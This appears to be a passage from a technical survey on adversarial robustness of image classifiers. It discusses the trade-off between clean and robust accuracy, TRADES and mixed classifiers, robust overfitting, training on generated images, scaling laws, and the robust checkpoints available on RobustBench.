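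*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this construction does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above make this objection plausible, because at a typical altered input the 10,000 shifted features favour the wrong class by millions to one, even after allowing for x₁. An ideal classifier that knew the distribution exactly would also choose the wrong class, so it is doubtful that the attack left the true class unchanged. By contrast, a faint pattern on a photograph of a ship does not make a person doubt that it is a ship.

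Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a model that must also ignore these patterns will lose the accuracy they provided.

### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes nearly coincide, no classifier can be both accurate and robust on them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. They did this for four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

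| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every dataset, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, so no allowed alterations can turn two such images into the same image. Distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger. The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

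Yang and colleagues prove that if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is accurate and robust to alterations of size less than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An alteration of size less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the input's own class remains the nearest.

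Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, not just those in a training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets and that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They still conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic", and they argue that the distribution Tsipras and colleagues constructed lacks the separation found in real images.

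The measurements by Yang and colleagues rule out one simple cause of the trade-off, near-identical images with different labels, but they do not rule out the conflict between reliable and weak features. The classes in the constructed distribution overlap, yet a finite sample from it would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, while the attacker's budget is 0.06. The ℓ∞ distance counts only the largest difference, so in high dimensions nearly any two unrelated examples are far apart.

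Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that current training is partly responsible for the trade-off. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 93.45% on training images and 43.51% on test images. The network was thus both accurate and robust on images it had seen but did not generalize well to new ones.

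They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on any one part. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.66%. Gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and for classic adversarial training, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

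### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues show that a trade-off can arise even if a perfect classifier exists, the model is flexible enough to represent it, and every altered example has the correct label. Their simplest case is linear regression with three inputs, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. When several sets of weights fit the training data, training selects the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

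Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the training set contains one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), so only the first weight is wrong. Now suppose we add the input (1, 1, 0), standing in for an altered example, with its correct target of 1. This adds only the constraint that the first two weights sum to 1, and the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which had been right by luck, is wrong. If the inputs vary independently around zero, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75.

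The extra example was accurate, but the data still did not determine all three weights, and the trainer chose wrong values. Enough further examples would determine the weights and remove the error. A trade-off of this kind should therefore shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training fell as they used more labelled images.

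This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who saw the harm appear as they added data. Both findings may hold, but at different training set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a concurrent proof by Min and colleagues that, for small alterations, the gap in clean error first grows with the size of the training set and then shrinks to zero. For alterations large enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

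The finite-data explanation assumes that the allowed perturbations never change the correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that people are barely affected by perturbations of the usual size, which makes them an example of an accurate and robust classifier. This argument is plausible for a budget of 8/255, but it doesn't establish how much data a network would need to match people.

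Robust self-training is a suggested remedy for the loss of clean accuracy. An ordinary network labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on both these and the original images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never increases the clean error in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, half a million extra images raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8%, still below the 95.2% of ordinary training.

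Preetum Nakkiran proposed that the trade-off arises because the model is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) revisits this explanation. A robust boundary between classes may be more complicated than an accurate one, so a model may be able to represent the accurate one but not the robust one. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the trade-off in deep networks, which can fit even random labels perfectly. However, fitting random labels requires the right output only at the training images, while robustness requires it throughout a small region around each image. Capacity clearly did matter for the very small networks that could learn MNIST normally but failed under PGD training.

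### TRADES

In classic adversarial training, the perturbation budget is the only setting that controls the trade-off, because the loss depends only on the altered images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives a loss with an adjustable balance between robust and clean accuracy.

They start from the errors a model makes under attack. An image counts as a robust error if the model already misclassifies it, or if the model classifies it correctly but some allowed alteration changes the answer. These cases cannot overlap, so

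robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share of clean images that it classifies correctly but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The RobustBench figures for the TRADES network imply a robust error of 46.92%, made up of 15.08% natural error and 31.84% boundary error. The Mądry network has a lower natural error, 12.86%, but a higher boundary error, 43.10%.

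Reducing either natural error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into strips of width ε that belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless but more robust, with a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

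Neither error can serve directly as a training loss, because each is a count that stays constant under most small changes of the weights and so provides no gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace both with a smooth loss φ. In the two-class case, the label Y is +1 or −1, and the model computes a score f(X) whose sign is its prediction. The derivation then has three steps:

1. The model is wrong on a clean image when f(X) · Y is zero or negative. The smooth substitute for the natural error is φ(f(X) · Y), which is large in that case.
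2. An alteration X′ changes the prediction when f(X) and f(X′) have opposite signs, so that their product is negative. The substitute for the boundary error is the largest value of φ(f(X) · f(X′)/λ) over all allowed X′, where λ is a positive constant. If the boundary lies within reach, the attacker can make the product zero, and since φ(0) is at least 1, the substitute is at least as large as the error it replaces.
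3. Adding the two gives the loss to minimise.

For suitable choices of φ, they prove an upper bound, built from these two terms, on how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. The exact bound applies another function to the first term. They drop this function for simplicity and use λ to set the balance between the terms. They also prove that no better bound of this kind holds for every possible distribution. The bound can still be loose on a particular dataset, although it was close when they tested it on MNIST ones and threes.

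For more than two classes, the loss becomes

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

Here L is the cross-entropy on the clean image, f(x) is the list of predicted class probabilities, D measures how much two such lists differ, and β equals 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues give cross-entropy as an example of D too, but implementations commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy between the two predictions minus a term that depends only on the clean prediction.

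PGD finds x′ as in classic training, but it maximises the change in the prediction instead of the loss on the true label. Both this change and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so Zhang and colleagues add a tiny random perturbation before starting the attack. The second term does not use the label, so a trainer can apply it to unlabelled images.

Suppose that a model gives two classes the probabilities (0.8, 0.2) on a clean image and (0.4, 0.6) on the altered one, and that the first class is correct. Classic adversarial training uses only the altered image:

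−ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92

TRADES adds the clean loss and β times the divergence:

- Clean loss: −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22
- Divergence: 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33
- Total for β = 1: about 0.56
- Total for β = 6: about 2.23

Now suppose the model becomes less confident on the clean image, with probabilities of (0.6, 0.4), but its prediction on the altered image stays the same. The clean loss rises to 0.51, and the divergence falls to 0.08. The total rises slightly to 0.59 for β = 1, but falls to about 1.00 for β = 6. A large β therefore favors less confident predictions on clean images if that makes the model's predictions more stable. The classic loss would be 0.92 in both cases, because it ignores the clean prediction.

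Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by another 2. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

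With a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% PGD-20 accuracy for β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% for β = 6. Zhang and colleagues list 87.30% and 47.04% for the classic network of Mądry and colleagues, so TRADES with β = 1 was slightly better on both. Of the two TRADES networks, the RobustBench leaderboard includes the one with β = 6, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is nine points higher than the classic network's.

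### MART and mixed classifiers

TRADES applies the same weight β to every image. MART, a 2020 training method, instead reweights the examples that the network misclassifies, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). The idea is that misclassified images need different treatment from those that are correctly classified but close to the boundary.

RobustBench lists a MART network with 87.50% clean and 56.29% robust accuracy, both higher than the TRADES network's. The comparison is unfair to TRADES because the MART network had additional training images. A network of the same design trained with extra images and a TRADES loss reached 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, so these entries provide no evidence that MART's reweighting itself improves the trade-off.

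A different approach is to train two networks and combine their answers. In MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues mix the class probabilities of a standard network and a robust one:

(1 − α) · standard + α · robust, with α between 0.5 and 1

The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues first round the standard network's output, so that its top class gets a probability of 1 and all others 0. When the two networks predict different classes, the combined prediction then follows the robust network only if that network's probability for its own top class exceeds its probability for the standard network's class by more than (1 − α)/α.

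With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose the standard network chooses "deer" and the robust network gives "ship" 0.7 and "deer" 0.2. The mixture is 0.56 for "ship" and 0.36 for "deer", so the robust network's answer wins. If the robust network is less certain, with 0.4 for "ship" and 0.3 for "deer", the mixture is 0.32 for "ship" and 0.44 for "deer", so the standard network's answer wins. On clean images, the standard network can correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. Under attack, the standard network is nearly always wrong, but when the robust network is right, its answer usually still wins.

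To widen the difference in confidence, Bai and colleagues transform the robust network's class scores with a three-parameter formula that pushes small scores towards zero and amplifies large ones. They choose the parameters and α by trying 512 combinations, requiring the mixture to keep about 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack on the CIFAR datasets. Neither network needs further training.

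On CIFAR-10, the mixture has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%, compared with 93.27% and 71.07% for its robust member alone. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87 points. The boundary error on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.20% to 25.48%, so an attacker can undo the whole gain in clean accuracy and a little more. The mixture is still a good choice for someone who expects few attacks. Every image also has to go through both networks, but the extra computation was as little as 24.79% of what a leading robust classifier needs, because the robust network was much larger than the other one.

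Rounding the standard network's output creates the kind of zero gradient that has made other defences look robust when they were not. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted AutoAttack to get around the rounding. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.71% under the adapted attack, compared with 70.08% under the usual AutoAttack. This is the designers' own evaluation, but the mixing rule gives some independent reason to trust it. As long as the robust network gives the right answer by the required margin, no attack on the standard network can change the result.

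Bai and colleagues also compared mixing with TRADES on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They mixed an ordinary network with a TRADES network trained at β = 6 and varied the balance. At the same clean accuracy, the mixture was more robust than TRADES networks trained with smaller values of β. A TRADES network as large as the two combined did no better than the original, though the researchers suspect its training schedule did not suit its size. A user can change a mixture's balance in seconds, whereas changing β means training a new network.

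### Whether the gap is closing

On CIFAR-10, robust networks now lose much less clean accuracy than they once did. The most robust network on the leaderboard correctly classifies 93.68% of images when they are clean and 73.71% under attack. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2023, the same design as the leaderboard's ordinary network, reaches 93.69% on clean images, about one point below the ordinary network, and 63.89% under attack. However, both robust networks trained on millions of synthetic images, and ordinary training benefits from extra data too. With half a million unlabelled images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy to 96.4%, nearly three points above both robust networks.

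CIFAR-10 is also a favourable case, since Bai and colleagues found the trade-off most pronounced on CIFAR-100. In 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle. Researchers continue to propose methods to address it, such as *Generalist++* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026).

Recent theory also describes cases where no amount of data removes the loss of clean accuracy. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites work by Javanmard and colleagues that describes the trade-off exactly for linear models and sets limits on what any algorithm can achieve. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points from examples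 in their input. Outside one special case, adversarial training lowers these models' clean accuracy by a fixed amount for any budget above zero, even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues' separation proof does not apply here because such clouds always overlap.

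## Overfitting, training data and model size

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found, as Yang and colleagues did, that an adversarially trained network was far more robust on its CIFAR-10 training images than on test images, where its robust accuracy was only 47%. They suspected that CIFAR-10 is large enough for ordinary learning but too small for robust learning.

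### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple problem with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each input is a list of d numbers. Each input is the centre of its class, θ* for +1 or −θ* for −1, plus random noise in every entry. The vector θ* has Euclidean length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d.

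The weights of the linear classifier are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This average estimates the centre. One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but for 99% robust accuracy against a fixed ℓ∞ budget ε of up to 1/4, the classifier needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25. After one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise that is typically several times larger. On a clean test input, the noise largely cancels over the 10,000 entries, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the noise adds up instead of cancelling. The attack lowers the score by about 12,100, while the average clean score is 10,000, so robust accuracy is around 30%. With ten training examples,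 the weights are less noisy and the attack lowers the score by about 4,300, so the classifier is almost always right, even under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can expect a robust accuracy much above 50%, which is what guessing gives, with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d training examples. In the proof, the centre is random, and so few noisy examples give only a weak estimate of it, with every entry smaller than ε. An attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1, after which the training data no longer helps to tell the two classes apart.

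A classifier can be both accurate and robust here, unlike in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The linear classifier with the true centre as its weights is both, but finding it takes more data.

How much more data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs with every entry either −1 or +1. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough. A fixed thresholding layer, similar to the filters that Mądry and colleagues' network learned on MNIST, greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

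### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely makes a network worse on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training is different. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% under a ten-step PGD attack. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

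| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet network was a published robust checkpoint that was trained further with its original settings, so a checkpoint can lose much of its robustness through continued training alone. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and they gave lower peak robustness.

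The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy instead of the last one. Its effect led researchers to reassess several years of apparent progress. The 56.6% robust accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran the same code to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Classic adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the attack Zhang and colleagues used. Most of the reported advantage of TRADES over classic adversarial training therefore came from the choice of checkpoint.

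Classic adversarial training compares a little less favourably under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 53.42% for the network from Rice and colleagues and 53.08% for TRADES, but the Rice network is twice as wide. The two methods seem about equal in robust accuracy.

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set inflates that accuracy. Rice and colleagues therefore also chose a checkpoint by its robust accuracy on 1,000 images held out from the training set. With a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test set itself, so the inflation was small.

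Without early stopping, standard remedies for overfitting gave a final robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, below what early stopping alone achieved. These remedies included penalties on large weights, cutout (blanking out a square of each image) and mixup (blending pairs of images). Larger networks also overfitted, although their best checkpoints were better than those of smaller networks. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 additional unlabelled images did clearly better than early stopping alone, at 59.8%.

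### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average. After each update, the trainer computes

new average = τ · old average + (1 − τ) · current weights

A common value of τ is 0.995, which averages over roughly the last 200 updates. Training continues from the current weights, but the trainer tests and publishes the averaged weights. Each update partly fits quirks of its batch, and averaging cancels some of them. The average also tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Networks from flat regions often do better on new data, though researchers do not fully understand why.

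Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, searches directly for flat regions. For each batch, the trainer makes adversarial images as usual, then shifts the weights a small distance in a direction that raises the loss on those images. The trainer computes the gradient at the shifted weights, undoes the shift and applies the gradient to the original weights. The network can then reach a low training loss only if nearby weights also give a low loss, which makes it harder to fit the training images with finely tuned weights.

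On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with this method has 85.36% clean accuracy and 56.17% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is about three points higher than that of the TRADES network with the same architecture, and its clean accuracy is no lower.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the additional data need not have labels. In the Gaussian problem from Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples is accurate but not robust, yet it can label further examples well enough to train a robust one. Irrelevant examples in the unlabelled data increase the number of relevant ones needed. If only half of the unlabelled data belong to the task, that number doubles.

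On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with the TRADES loss reached 62.5% robust accuracy under PGD, using 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that also supplied CIFAR-10. TRADES without the extra images reached 55.4%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave no robustness to PGD, so the extra images helped robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

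Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 SVHN images, and training with those images still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point, so the labels mattered little in this test. The additional images also seem to provide some of the same benefit as adversarial weight perturbation. Among the RobustBench networks trained with additional data, one that used weight perturbation has a robust accuracy of 60.04%, only half a point above the network from Carmon and colleagues.

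Few datasets come with half a million extra images of the right kind, so researchers turned to generated ones. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), most of the improvement came from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. With 100 million of its images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 66.10%, 8.96 points above the previous best without outside data. A network trained only on one million generated images was also more robust than one trained on the 50,000 real images.

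This is surprising, because the generator had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. But a good generator produces new images rather than copies, so the classifier sees many more of the possible variations within a class. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions under which generated images help. The network that labels the images must be accurate, the generator must rarely produce images that fool that network, and the generator must produce realistic images often enough.

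In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same training method but used a newer diffusion model. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID) was 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the older model. FID measures image quality by comparing the feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The newer model generates images of a specified class, so the images came with labels. In each training batch, 20% to 30% of the images were real and the rest were generated.

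The following figures are for a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. The first row is an earlier network of the same design, trained without additional images. One epoch means 50,000 training images, real or generated.

| Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
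| 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The networks with more images also trained for longer, so the gain did not come from the data alone. But without new data, longer training would have led to robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues report that the generated images eliminated this overfitting, which suggests that it is largely caused by too little data.

The benefit of generated images depends on the data used to train the generator. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes. Using one million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet gave a robust accuracy of 23.40%, compared with 21.56% for an earlier network trained without generated images. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.30%. Most of that improvement came from data outside TinyImageNet, which is an encouraging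 sign that weights trained on a larger dataset could bring the same benefit.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) proposed using the diffusion model's internal features as an additional training signal for the classifier. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including when the classifier already trained on generated images.

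### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators or generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Across more than 200 runs, they fitted the formula

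L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss on the test set, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images, nearly all of which the network trains on only once. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

B and E depend on image quality. For a hypothetical perfect generator with an FID of zero, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. For the best real generator, the formula gives B as about 7.5 and E as about 0.56.

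Their best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, including some repeats. For those numbers, the formula gives

0.06 (network size) + 0.08 (amount of data) + 0.56 (remainder) ≈ 0.70

Most of the loss comes from a term that neither a larger network nor more images can reduce. The other two terms fall slowly. Halving the model-size term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images.

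Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss L to accuracy with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. The line predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. It gives 73.7% for the best network, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the prediction is accurate to within about a point.

If only E remains, the predicted accuracy is about 90% with perfect generated images and 84% with images from the best real generator. A different fitted formula, in which poor data limit the benefit of larger datasets, gives an E of 0.52 and a ceiling of about 87% with perfect images. The ceiling is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, and both estimates extrapolate far beyond any network trained in the study.

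The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size (N) and training data (D). Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 · N · D for a language model, partly because each update includes a ten-step attack. With good images, N and D should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the 267-million-weight network from Wang and colleagues was too large for its amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a 79-million-weight network on more images, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

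Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors at the time. Such a long extrapolation is very rough, but even a large error would leave the goal out of reach for this method.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports more encouraging results for larger models. Across many image models, the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But these attacks were random perturbations, masks and natural-looking corruptions, none of which used the model's gradient to find its weaknesses, so the result gives little reason to expect size alone to protect a model against PGD.

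### Attacked images that lose their class

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high.

The three people classified about 64% of these images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

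The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

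This weakens the usual assumption that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 never changes the right answer, and it means that part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the test itself. However, the judges were three of the researchers, and the images are tiny. People did about 25% better on the unaltered images, which implies that they still misread more than a tenth of them. The attack therefore caused only some of their errors, and the close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

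### The best scores so far

As of April 2026, the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Among networks of the same size (WideResNet-28-10), robust accuracy rose from 59.53% in 2019 with unlabelled images to 63.38% in 2021 with generated images and 67.31% in 2023 with better generated images. Better data therefore account for much of the progress.

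In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher score than the leader's. Their vision transformer has 302 million weights and reaches 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, although one of their tables gives 74.94%. They trained it with TRADES on the 50 million images from Wang and colleagues.

Vision transformers had a reputation for doing badly on small datasets. In the experiments, a smaller transformer with 85 million weights reached only 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on the real CIFAR-10 images alone. Training with nine generated images for every real one raised its accuracy to 73.77%.

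Much of the new record comes from longer training. After 2,000 epochs, the large transformer had a robust accuracy of 72.17%, only 1.5 points above the wide residual network that Wang and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs. Training for 10,000 epochs, which used each generated image about eight times, raised the transformer's robust accuracy by another 2.8 points to 74.97%. The fairest comparison is probably with the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which also trained for 10,000 epochs and reached 73.71%. The transformer was trained on fewer and slightly worse images than that network.

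Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and neither their CIFAR-10 nor their CIFAR-100 network was on RobustBench in April 2026. They set aside no validation images and compared training settings by accuracy on test images, which may have raised the score slightly. On the other hand, they used the last checkpoint instead of picking the best one, and their model is a plain transformer without added defences, the kind of model for which AutoAttack is most reliable. The result is credible but needs independent confirmation.

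CIFAR-100 remains much harder than CIFAR-10. In April 2026, the 2023 network from Wang and colleagues led the CIFAR-100 ranking on RobustBench, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. A network of the same design trained without additional images reaches 30.03% robust accuracy, so 50 million generated images and longer training added nearly 13 points, about as much as on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues report 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy for their large transformer. CIFAR-100 has only 500 real training images per class, and many practical datasets have fewer. People working with such datasets may be unable to train a good image generator, let alone pay for thousands of epochs of adversarial training, but they can start from weights that someone else has trained.

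## Public robust checkpoints and what they carry over to a new task

The easiest place to find robust weights is RobustBench, which offers most of the networks on its leaderboard for download. In 2021, Croce and colleagues counted more than 80 models in this collection, called the model zoo. It now has 162 entries for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks alone, with 95 for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 29 for ImageNet. One line of code loads any of them by name.

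For a new task, the ImageNet networks are usually the best starting point because they were trained on larger and more varied photographs. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early family of them, mostly residual networks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) added much larger networks. It came from the group behind ARES 2.0, a software library for attacking and training robust classifiers. The most robust of these larger networks is a Swin transformer, a vision transformer in which image patches exchange information mainly with their neighbours. A Swin transformer of the same size from *MIMIR* (2023), a method based on filling in hidden parts of images, is about as robust.

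In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ConvNeXt networks and plain vision transformers (ViT) in several sizes. They changed the first layers of most of these to a convolutional stem. The table lists some models from the model zoo, with their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Source | Adversarial training data | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
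|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
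| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 77.00% | 57.70% |
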